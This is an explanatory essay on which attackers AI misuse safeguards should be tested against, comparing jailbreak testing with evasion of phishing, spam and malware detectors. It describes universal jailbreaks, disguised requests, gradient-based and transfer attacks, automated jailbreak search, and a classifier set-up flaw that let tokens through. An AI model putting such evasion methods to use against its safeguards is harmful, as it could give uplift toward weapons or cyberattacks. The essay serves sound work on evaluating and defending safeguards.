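# Which attackers should AI misuse safeguards be tested against? Lessons from computer security

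## Safeguards, jailbreaks and attacker models

A large language model is an AI system that reads text and writes a reply. Companies that offer these models try to stop people from using them to do harm, especially to build chemical or biological weapons or break into computer systems. Any measure with that purpose is a *safeguard*, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or closing a user's account. Developers and government institutes test safeguards by attacking them. Some hire or invite a *red team*, a group of people who look for weaknesses so that the owner can fix them before attackers find them. Others automate much of the work.

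Testing a safeguard against one kind of attacker shows only how it fares against that kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report putting a set of filters around Claude Opus 4, a model from their employer Anthropic, and running a bounty programme for people who could break through. Participants sent 569,000 queries, and nobody found a single attack that drew out answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives. Experts working outside the programme did find attacks that worked broadly on the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Someone who read only the bounty result would overrate the filters against a well-equipped expert, while the experts' result gives little idea of how an ordinary user would fare.

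Earlier research on machine-learning security concentrated on attacks that an algorithm computes, but *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) repeats a saying that real attackers do not compute gradients. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry and concluded that research often assumes attackers have information they would seldom have in practice. The attacker that a test of AI safeguards should imitate depends partly on what the safeguards are and how much of them an attacker can see.

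### The layers of a hosted model's safeguards

A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, and users reach it through a chat page or a programming interface, so the developer can combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists these safeguards for the model GPT-6 Astra: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats.

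Models learn to refuse requests through training that adjusts their *weights*, the numbers that determine what they write. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Filters are usually classifiers, separate models that score a text for harmfulness. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two. One reads the user's input. The other reads the reply as the model writes it and estimates, after each token (a word or piece of a word), whether the full reply will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. The output classifier stops many common attacks, and the input classifier blocks attempts to get round it, such as requests for a coded reply. In automated tests on attack attempts that the developers had held back from training, a later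 version of the system refused over 95%, compared with 14% without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more legitimate users.

The connections between safeguard layers also need testing. In the bounty test of Sharma and colleagues' early prototype, one participant seemed to have beaten the whole system. The developers then found that an error in the system's set-up had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier raised a flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

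Account monitoring works more slowly than a filter but can consider many conversations together. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it identified through automated safeguards and its own investigators and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it judges riskier. With account monitoring, every blocked attempt leaves a trace that may get the attacker's account banned, a risk that testers don't face if the developer has exempted them from bans.

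*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts the same measures by function. System safeguards stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards stop that person from using the system at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective as new attacks appear. The institute also recommends that developers who make claims about their safeguards state which threat actors they considered and what assumptions they made.

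### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. Anthropic notes in a proposal for rating jailbreaks that some unblock only minor undesirable behaviour, while others open up a wide range of harmful outputs. A *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because of *uplift*, the additional harm an attacker can do with the model compared with other available means. An untrained person attempting a complex scientific process cannot check the model's answers, so they must be reliable. The answers must also be specific and cover nearly every step. An attack that works on one question in ten, or yields only textbook generalities, does not give that person enough help to complete the process.

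The designers of each test decide how many questions count as "most" and how much detail counts as an answer. Sharma and colleagues set ten questions. No participant got the guarded model to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model, and when the developers required similar detail, no participant got more than six answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses "universal jailbreak" for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. By that definition, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The two results are compatible because the thresholds, systems and attackers all differed.

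An attacker who gets past a safeguard also needs the model's answers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, first in plain form and then with two attacks that disguise both the request and the reply. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A novice who relied on the disguised replies would have received many wrong answers without being able to tell which were wrong. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less. Security researchers similarly define *evasion* as changing a malicious item so that it gets past a detector and still works as intended.

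### The parts of an attacker model

An *attacker model*, which security writers also call a "threat model", is a stated assumption about who attacks and how. Grosse and colleagues describe the usual academic form, which covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. They add cost, arguing that people attack only when the benefit exceeds it. For a test of AI safeguards, it helps to specify six parts of the attacker model.

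The attacker's *goal* determines what counts as success, which may be one forbidden answer or a whole chain of them. *Knowledge* is what the attacker knows about the system, such as which filters it has. *Access* is what the attacker can see and change. An attacker with *black-box* access sees only the model's replies, while one with *white-box* access also sees its internals. *Skill* includes both the ability to break models and expertise in a subject such as biology, and an attacker may have one without the other. *Budget* includes time and the number of attempts as well as money. *Method* is what the attacker does.

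Developers seldom specify all of this. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' safety policies. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia gave none for weapons or for cyberattacks. OpenAI defined a "novice" as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Magic, a smaller developer, gave the most concrete description, a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Zhang argues that a standard of realism means little until the developer has said whose reality it refers to. That seems right, since a tester could hardly use "well-resourced" to decide how many attempts to allow.

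A novice with a chat account wants working instructions for something they could not otherwise do. They have little skill in either jailbreaking or the harmful task, know nothing about the filters, and see only a reply or a refusal. Their resources are a monthly subscription, some free evenings and perhaps a second account if the developer closes the first. They will probably paste in a jailbreak that someone else has published and, if it fails, try *manual iteration*, rewriting the prompt after each refusal until the model complies.

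A machine-learning specialist with the same goal could download an *open-weight* model, one whose weights the developer has released to the public. This attacker has white-box access, rented hardware, months to work and no account to lose. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from such a model, its holder can switch off any additional filters, and the developer cannot patch it afterwards. The specialist therefore hardly needs a jailbreak. A hosted model's safeguards matter to this attacker only if that model is clearly more capable than the open one. Against those safeguards, the specialist has only black-box access, but far more skill than the novice.

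Figures for effort need the same care. The institute needed ten minutes of expert time to break one system's protection against biological misuse with a publicly known attack. Another system, released six months apart from the first, took over seven hours of expert time and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop anything like the second attack. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses a *safety case* to connect such effort to risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting.

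### What computing a gradient means

In the notation of Grosse and colleagues, F(ω, x) is the output of a model with weights ω on an input x. Suppose that an attacker wants some other output t, say the label "harmless" from a program that detects malicious files. Let L measure how far the model's output is from t. The *gradient* of L with respect to x, written ∇ₓL, is a list with one number for each component of the input, and each number tells how fast L would rise or fall if that component grew a little. The attacker then changes the input by a small step of size η in the direction that lowers L:

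x′ = x − η ∇ₓL(F(ω, x), t)

Repeating the step moves the output towards t, though the output may never reach it. One gradient calculation shows which way to change every component at once, whereas an attacker without the gradient can only try changes and see what happens. A word cannot change by a small fraction, so attacks on language models use the gradient to shortlist replacements and then test them. Attacks that use the gradient in either way are called *gradient-based*.

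Gradient-based attacks normally need white-box access, because calculating a gradient means working backwards through the model's layers and using the weights at each one. A user of a chat page sees only the reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that these attacks also take a lot of computation, and that most commercial systems do not give the full access they typically require.

An attacker can get round the obstacle in two ways. If the target returns a numerical score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making many small changes and recording how the score moves, but this takes many queries, and a chat reply contains no such score. Alternatively, as Grosse and colleagues describe, an attacker can compute the attack on one model and transfer it to another whose internals they can't access. The specialist with downloaded weights could try this against a hosted model, but would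 have to test whether the attack still works there.

### Gradients, automation and adaptation

Discussions of attacks often contrast "sophisticated" algorithms with "simple" prompts, which conflates three separate distinctions. The first is whether the attack uses a gradient or other information to guide each change. The second is whether the attack is automated or manual, meaning whether a program or a person makes the attempts. The third is whether the attack is *static*, meaning fixed in advance, or *adaptive*, meaning changed in response to the target's replies or defences. Either a person or a program can adapt an attack.

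A program can search for jailbreaks without using gradients. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests with HackAgent, a toolkit that uses one model to attack another, scores the replies and logs every attempt. HackAgent generated hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful aims against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, whose weights are not public. A person can do the same kind of search by hand, though more slowly. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes the black-box attacker as someone who watches inputs and outputs and refines prompts by trial and error.

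OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports static regression tests, which check the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated red teaming.

| Attack | Gradient? | Who makes the attempts? | Static or adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text computed on an open-weight model and sent unchanged to a hosted one | Yes, from the open model | A program | Static towards the hosted model |
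| HackAgent's attacker model against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | None from the targets | A program | Adaptive where the chosen algorithm uses the replies |
| A bounty participant rewriting prompts, as in Sharma and colleagues' test | No | A person | Adaptive |
| OpenAI's regression tests on earlier jailbreaks | None needed to replay them | A program | Static |

A novice who pastes in a published jailbreak and gives up when it fails is a manual, static attacker. Some cases are harder to classify as manual or automated. Cunningham and colleagues' bounty test included 569,000 queries, which are hard to explain by typing alone, so at least some of the "human" red teamers probably used scripts.

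The distinctions also affect how to read an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests or attempts on which an attack works. A low rate in a regression test is good evidence that known holes are still closed, but weak evidence about undiscovered ones. Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on how many attempts are allowed, and Zhang asks whether five or a hundred better reflects the attacker's time and money. If an attack works on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in five tries about 23% of the time, and in a hundred tries more than 99% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks one wording will often block similar ones. On a hosted model, a hundred blocked attempts may also get the attacker's account closed.

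## How real attackers got past phishing and spam detectors

The saying "real attackers don't compute gradients" comes from research on spam and phishing. The 2022 paper of that name, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, argues that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice rely on simple tactics, while researchers mostly study elaborate ones. Its six authors work at two universities and at companies including Meta and Norton. According to their 2023 conference slides, the idea grew out of a July 2022 research seminar where several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess".

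Most of the evidence concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to collect passwords or card numbers. Machine-learning detectors are meant to recognise these pages before anyone falls for them. Researchers who attack these detectors usually look for an *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly so that a model no longer classifies it correctly. They often use a gradient to compute the change and keep it too small for a person to notice.

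### One month of doubtful pages

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts are weak evidence about attackers' methods, because people report the failures they notice, and someone who reports that a filter missed a phishing page will seldom know how the attacker got it through.

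The researchers then obtained data from a security company that sells a phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to compare a page's visual features, such as its logo and login form, with those of known brands. It gives each page a confidence score and then allows the page, blocks it, or sends it to a human analyst if the score is inconclusive.

In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The other pages they viewed differed from the detector's training data for ordinary reasons, such as a brand's new logo or a site whose background keeps changing.

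The tactics on the 100 pages were crude. On 25 pages the phisher changed the style of the company's name, on 23 the logo was blurry, and on 20 the phisher cropped it. Sixteen pages left out the company's name, 13 left out the logo, and six left out both. Other pages had stretched logos, duplicate forms, patterned backgrounds or misspelt login words. Some pages used more than one tactic, since the counts for all eleven add up to 147. Many of these tricks stop software from reading text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that such tactics are unlikely to come from gradient computations.

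### What the hundred pages can support

The 100 pages came from those the detector scored as doubtful, so they don't represent all successful evasions. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" score and never reached the analysts. An attacker who can compute gradients can keep adjusting a page until its score is well past the threshold. The most successful computed attacks would therefore be missing from the doubtful pages, while half-successful tricks would be common.

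Choosing pages by eye introduces another bias. A page with an invisible computed change looks like ordinary phishing, so two people viewing screenshots would have had little reason to keep it. Even a visible change doesn't show how the phisher found it. The phisher could have blurred a logo on a hunch or run a program that tried a thousand levels of blur.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit much of this. They write that they "cannot make such claims with certainty", and that the only way to be sure would be to ask the attacker. They end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering "We cannot prove it (yet)". In the paper's conclusion, they explain that perhaps attackers do compute gradients, but nobody can show it. The title therefore states as fact that real attackers don't compute gradients, when the study offers only a lack of contrary evidence. The study would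 probably have looked much the same if a few phishers had computed their attacks.

The study shows that simple tricks were enough to make a commercial detector uncertain, but it is less clear whether they beat the whole product. According to an entry in PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attack cases, the pages evaded the model that compares visual appearance, but other parts of the detection system caught them. The entry has the same eleven counts as the study, and its account, though second-hand, fits the original description of the pages as uncertain. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, call the roughly 9,000 pages "false negatives", which would mean that the detector had judged them harmless, but the original paper does not support that.

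The paper also makes an argument about effort that does not depend on the sample. A phisher who can get through by cropping a logo gains nothing by computing a subtler change. Computing one would also be awkward because the phisher cannot see the detector's score. They would have to subscribe to the security company's product, open their own page through it and wait to see whether the page was blocklisted. This argument is persuasive as long as simple tricks work. If the company trained its detector to recognise cropped and blurred logos, phishers would have more reason to try something else.

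### Later studies of real phishing pages

Later researchers have collected phishing pages in other ways, which reduces some of these biases. Ji et al. (2024) tested six visual-similarity detectors against more than 450,000 real phishing sites. They found that the detectors were less effective under real-world conditions and that visible manipulation significantly weakened those that rely on logos. Their set of pages was much larger, and because they tested six detectors, the result does not depend on one company's product.

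*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) studied messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months. Unlike the doubtful pages of July 2022, these messages had got past every security layer. Most belonged to small campaigns, which gave automated systems little data to learn from, and most of the web domains they led to were much older than the messages. An attacker can run small campaigns and use old domains without knowing anything about the detector's model. The sample leaves out messages that also fooled their recipients, which are the ones a phisher would count as successes.

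A phishing page has to get past the detector and then deceive a person, and a change that helps with one may hurt with the other. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 participants pages that had evaded one component of a real detector. Some pages fooled most participants, but others were easy to recognise. As Yuan and colleagues point out, the study had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison, so it cannot show whether the evasive changes made the pages more or less convincing.

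Yuan and colleagues compared how easily people spot evasive and ordinary phishing pages. They split 470 people into two equal groups and showed each person 15 screenshots, seven of them of legitimate pages. For one group, the other eight showed ordinary phishing pages. For the other group, four showed real attackers' evasive pages, taken from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had picked out, and four showed pages that Yuan's team had altered to evade its own detector. Participants spotted the real attackers' evasive pages more easily than the ordinary ones. Evading detection seems to have made the phishers' pages less convincing, much as disguising requests in Cunningham and colleagues' tests made Claude Opus 4's answers less accurate.

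The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary pages came from a dataset released in 2018 and had different makers, so some of the difference may come from how well each phisher copied the original site. The researchers also altered ordinary phishing pages themselves, which gives a cleaner test. Three of the four kinds of alteration, including a new background image, deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing did. Only added typos made the phishing clearly easier to notice. Even simple evasion therefore need not make a page less convincing. The detector in this experiment was a *random forest*, which takes a vote among many decision trees and has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow.

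### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as having four layers. The first looks for automation, such as scripts that send many requests in a short time. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen. The third compares the account's behaviour with that of normal users, and only the fourth examines the content of the post. The deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack are most useful in this last layer. Most research papers on evading a spam filter instead assume that one classifier reads the post and that the sender learns immediately whether it was blocked.

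The layers also share information. If a fake-account detector rates an account as suspicious, but not enough to block, the system can reduce the number of actions the account may take. After a layer flags a post as malicious, another component determines whether to ban the user, remove the post, demand proof that the user is human, or wait. Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which layer caught them and may get different responses to the same post, so they learn very little from repeated attempts.

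This case study describes a design from the inside and gives no figures for how many attacks each layer stops. It explains why an automated search against Facebook would be difficult, but gives no direct evidence of what spammers do. Apruzzese and colleagues' conference poster (2023) adds that only a small portion of malicious actions get through and that these take huge effort, but it gives no numbers either.

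The defence also relies on the fact that one spam post earns very little, so a professional spammer has to post a great deal, which makes the account look unusual. A patient spammer who posts rarely and imitates a normal user is harder to catch. The paper considers it acceptable for the behaviour layer to miss such people, because spammers who are out for money will seldom put in that much effort for a small expected return on each post. An AI developer can less easily tolerate such misses. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good set of answers, and can spread the attempts over weeks. Limits on volume would hinder this person much less than they hinder a spammer.

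### The 2021 anti-phishing contest

The third case is a public contest, studied through submission records that the organisers supplied. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter their code so that the pages looked the same but evaded seven machine-learning detectors. They could not see inside the detectors. For each page they submitted, they received a probability that it was phishing, and anything below 0.1 counted as an evasion. The contest ran for 42 days. Teams with equal numbers of evasions were ranked by how few queries they had sent.

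Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages.

| Place | Queries | Who and how | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, using expertise in web pages | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not described | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | One person, using expertise in web pages | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably an automated search | Day 42 |

Submitting all ten pages once used 70 queries, so the winners used the equivalent of fewer than five full submissions. Their attack used the fewest queries, the usual academic measure of effort, but it may have taken the most human labour. The third-placed contestant finished alone in 12 days, while the two winners took until the last day of the 42-day contest. Nobody outside the team knows how many of those days they spent working, since they made no submission before day 31. The fourth-placed team sent about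 31 times as many queries as the winners, and Apruzzese and colleagues think its attack needed little human effort.

The first- and third-placed teams relied on their expertise alone, which supports the claim that a skilled person does not need gradients. The contest is weaker evidence of which method attackers prefer, because its rules rewarded using few queries. The winners said they first planned to build a copy of the detectors' models and attack that, which takes many queries, but changed their minds when they saw how few the team then in the lead had used. Without the public ranking, they might well have chosen the automated approach.

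The contest gave its attackers unusually good feedback, since a phisher would not normally receive a precise probability after each attempt. Its results are still useful for deciding how many queries and working hours an attacker model should allow. A limit on queries mainly restricts automated attackers, and a limit on working hours mainly restricts people who write their attacks by hand. A safeguard test that reports only one of these limits could make either kind of attacker look weaker than they are.

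### What researchers had studied

To find out what academic work covered, Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 about attacking or defending machine-learning systems. Two of the researchers read each one independently, then compared their answers to twelve questions.

Of the 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning, although many companies use other methods, especially for data in tables. 63% of the papers used images as test data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five experimented on a system in real use. More than half tried to measure cost in some way, but none counted the attacker's working time, and only three gave an amount of money, which covered only expenses.

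These figures show a wide gap between the systems that researchers attacked and the ones that companies defend. They are less direct evidence about gradients, since the review's twelve questions did not cover whether an attack used them. The review also left out machine-learning conferences, so it describes only part of the field. According to the review, each paper may be sound, and the problem is what the papers neglect as a group.

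Grosse and colleagues studied the same gap by questioning practitioners whose systems might be attacked. According to *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), the slides for their study, they listed the attacker models most common in research. They then asked practitioners about their systems, including who can access their models and where their data comes from, and compared the answers with the list. The participants, recruited in 2023, included AI engineers and data engineers, and the researchers consider them representative of AI engineers in general.

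The survey can show that an attack would be impractical because outsiders lack the access it requires, but not which attacks took place. It also depends on practitioners knowing what their own systems expose. Yuan and colleagues similarly objected that several interview studies rely on participants' own understanding of attacks on machine learning. Still, the survey supports part of the case for simple attackers without relying on anyone to recognise a computed attack. If outsiders seldom have the model, few can calculate its gradient directly.

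Attacks that need only a model's outputs may also look stronger in papers than they are in practice. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu et al., 2025) tested such attacks on commercial online image classifiers. The attacks were less effective than in earlier papers, which had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu et al. attribute the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

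### Attacker models for whole systems

Apruzzese and colleagues draw two main conclusions about attacker models. One is that researchers should specify what the attacker knows about each component of the system and can do to it. Someone may know everything about a classifier but nothing about the software that prepares its inputs, and so have limited knowledge of the system as a whole. Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers used "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Some white-box attackers knew the training data, for instance, and others did not. The team would prefer researchers to write that an attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each named component.

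They also conclude that attacker models should include both the attacker's and the defender's costs. The defender first estimates how likely an attack is by comparing its cost with what the attacker would gain. The defender then combines that likelihood with the possible damage to estimate the risk, and decides whether a countermeasure is worth its cost. The cost of an attack should include the attacker's time and expertise. They suggest estimating this from the time it takes to write the attack's code, though they admit that the measure is imperfect.

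A Twitter exchange from July 2022, which the paper reproduces, shows what the two sides disagree about. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist for AI at the security company Sophos, had written that adversarial examples were not a first priority for his team. Battista Biggio, an academic who studies such attacks, replied that an automated search over many possible changes could still reveal blind spots in a complex system. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, asked why he should prioritise this threat when many more common attacks already got past detectors. He thought a criminal's main expense was not computation but building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues think that Biggio and Berlin both made valid points but had different attackers in mind. Berlin was thinking of a criminal business that attacks on a large scale, while researchers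 often imagine someone more subtle.

A defence designed for a weak attacker can also fail as soon as the attacker learns how it works. One of the paper's reviewers raised this objection and distinguished defences that hold against anyone who can only send queries from defences that depend on secrecy. The authors accepted the distinction but replied that attackers with limited knowledge are a likely threat, and that a defence against them is useful even if someone with perfect knowledge could break it.

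Some researchers have since used the lack of evidence about gradients as a reason to leave a defence out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. It argues that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient-based attacks outweigh their benefits. Its better reason for this view is that outsiders can't see the model's gradients or easily query it. The lack of observed cases adds little, because investigators would struggle to recognise one. Even a defender who could rule out gradients would still have to consider automated attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping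 the best.

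## Malware evasion and jailbreaking compared

Someone trying to get malware past a machine-learning detector has less freedom than a phisher, because the program still has to run and one wrong change can break it. A phishing page has to convince the person who reads it. Jailbreakers face a constraint similar to the malware writer's, because disguising a request can make the answer wrong, as Cunningham and colleagues' tests showed.

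### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced a way to get malware past PROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance. PROTECT relied mainly on a neural network that scored each file from −1,000, the most malicious, to 1,000. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that they bought a copy, took it apart to learn which properties of a file it measured, and read its scores in a log file on their own machine. It measured so many properties that they expected to need weeks or months to find the important ones. They then noticed that Cylance had approved some families of legitimate programs in advance, to avoid false alarms. When they added text from one of these, an online game, to malicious files, the scores jumped. WannaCry, the ransomware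 that hit hospitals in 2017, went from −1,000 to 545.

Skylight's researchers tried the same text on ten common malicious programs and then 384 others, and about 84% of the files passed. Skylight's own summary, quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, claims success with all of the ten and close to 90% of the larger sample. Cylance's internal tests gave a success rate of 50%, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice. The notice doesn't explain the difference, but rates the attacker's effort as low either way.

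It took people who could reverse-engineer a commercial product to find the weakness, but attackers could then use it with almost no skill by adding text to an existing program. Skylight had the whole product on its own computer, which suits computed attacks, but a good guess about the approved programs was enough. An attacker model for a case like this should specify whether the attacker has to find the weakness or only use it.

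BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. That is hard to reconcile with a 50% success rate in the company's own tests. Cylance added checks for tampering, changed the model so a few properties could not dominate the score, and removed the properties that were easiest to manipulate. It corrected the scoring on its own servers first, and the patch began reaching customers' computers on 21 July, three days after the disclosure. Cylance considered the problem fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining properties almost certainly left enough room for tampering, although it based this on attacks against image recognition and knew of no public evidence about program files.

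### Three years of malware contests

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which ran the 2021 phishing contest, covered only malware when it began in 2019. Hyrum Anderson, one of its founders, later co-wrote the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. Contestants received 50 working pieces of malware and had to alter them so that several detectors would classify them as harmless. Organisers ran each altered file in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer that records what a program does, and gave points only if the file still behaved like the original. The rules and scores are in *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a set of slides by Ceschin and Botacin, who won the competition twice.

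| Year | Detectors | What contestants could see | Winner | Evasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | Everything, with unlimited tries on their own computers | William Fleshman | 150 of 150 |
| 2020 | 3 | The inside of one detector and the output of the other two | Ceschin and Botacin | 150 of 150, with 741 queries |
| 2021 | 6 | Outputs only | Ceschin and Botacin | 196 of 300, with 600 queries |

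Few of the people who registered for the contest succeeded. MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that about 70 people registered in 2019 and 11 beat at least one detector. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that about 60 registered in 2020 and five succeeded. The 2020 runner-up was a security practitioner who had only recently started learning about machine learning, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*.

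The winners relied mainly on knowing how programs and detectors work. Successful contestants in 2019 added data to the malware, copied in parts of legitimate programs, or compressed the file. Ceschin and Botacin hid the malware inside a new program that looked harmless. In 2020 they needed fewer than five queries per evasion, but that figure leaves out most of their preparation. They had built one of the three detectors and had attacked another the year before. Their research group, SECRET (2020), says it also tested altered files in its own sandbox before submitting any.

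Kaspersky's team tried both gradients and its own expertise in the 2021 contest. It trained a stand-in detector on public data that it assumed the other contestants had used, then used gradients to find changes that would lower the detector's score. The altered files fooled other detectors the team had trained on the same data, but five of the six contest detectors still caught them. The sixth was so poor that almost any change confused it. The team then worked out which properties mattered and made its malware look like legitimate software. That would have earned about 180 points and second place, but some of the files failed in the contest's sandbox, and the team finished sixth. This was one team's attempt, but it illustrates how an attack computed on a stand-in can fail on the real target.

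Automation also had some success. The contestant in third place made 114 evasions with 55,701 queries, too many to have sent by hand. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the best detectors missed fewer than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions. The query totals in Ceschin and Botacin's slides add up to 86,860, so the third-place contestant probably made nearly two thirds of the attempts behind that percentage. A success rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to how well a skilled attacker who makes 600 good attempts will do.

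The detectors may also have been stricter than a commercial product could be. The rules allowed false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless files in a hidden test set. But when Kaspersky's team submitted ordinary programs, including many that come with Windows, the winning detector flagged most of them. Filters on AI models involve the same trade-off between catching misuse and blocking harmless requests.

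### What carries over to jailbreaking

| | Malware evasion | Jailbreaking a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The file around the harmful code | The wording or format of the request |
| What must survive | The program's behaviour | The usefulness of the answer |
| Feedback | A verdict and sometimes a score | A refusal, a cut-off reply or an answer |
| Unseen rehearsal | On a bought copy of the product | Only on other models |
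| What attackers reuse | A way of disguising files | A prompt template |
| The defender's response | Updates to customers' computers | Updates to the service and account bans |

During the last five days of the 2020 malware contest, a software error made the system accept every altered file as working, even if it crashed. The organisers announced Ryan Reeves as the winner, then found the error and gave first place to Ceschin and Botacin. A jailbreak test that counts every reply other than a refusal as a success has the same flaw, because it doesn't check that the attack worked. Malware authors can check their work by running it, and so can someone who asks a model for computer code, but a novice who asks for a laboratory procedure can't check it that way.

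The feedback attackers get varies a lot within each field. Skylight could read exact scores, while the 2021 malware contestants learned only whether a detector had passed the file. Carlini's slides on attacking real systems, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, note that malware authors usually get almost no chance to query the detector and don't know which properties it measures. A chat model may reveal more, because a worded refusal can show an attacker which part of the request triggered it, though a filter that only cuts off the reply reveals less.

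Attackers in both fields can reuse a method once somebody has found it. Skylight used the same game text on hundreds of files, and Ceschin and Botacin published their code and built a website that disguises files automatically. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, used fixed templates to apply 28 jailbreaks to every question in their tests. But reuse can expose an attack. SECRET noticed that files with the same disguise resemble one another, which a defender can detect. The provider of a hosted model could look for recurring templates in the same way, and is better placed to do so because all requests pass through its computers.

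A team at the Technische Universität Braunschweig built the winning detector of 2020. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes how the team combined several models with a *stateful* defence, which takes earlier submissions into account. This defence is the closest thing in these contests to the account monitoring that AI companies use.

### Where the comparison fails

Skylight's researchers did all their work on their own copy of Cylance's product, and Cylance learned of it only after they had gone to the press. By contrast, the user of a hosted model sends every attempt to the provider, which can close the account. A specialist can practise on an open-weight model instead, but may find, as Kaspersky's team did, that the attack does not transfer. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, drew a related lesson from attacking machine-learning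 systems at Microsoft, where he found that access control and permissions still mattered most. A safeguard test without bans imitates an attacker who can keep opening new accounts, someone more capable than most novices.

A larger difference is that malware authors already have the malware and use evasion only to deliver it, while jailbreakers need the model to produce what they want. This gives the defender a second chance to stop the attack, by filtering the reply. The model also has to understand the disguised request to answer it, so a disguise that confuses the model can make the answer worse. Fooling an antivirus program doesn't make the malware any worse, because the program plays no part in making it work.

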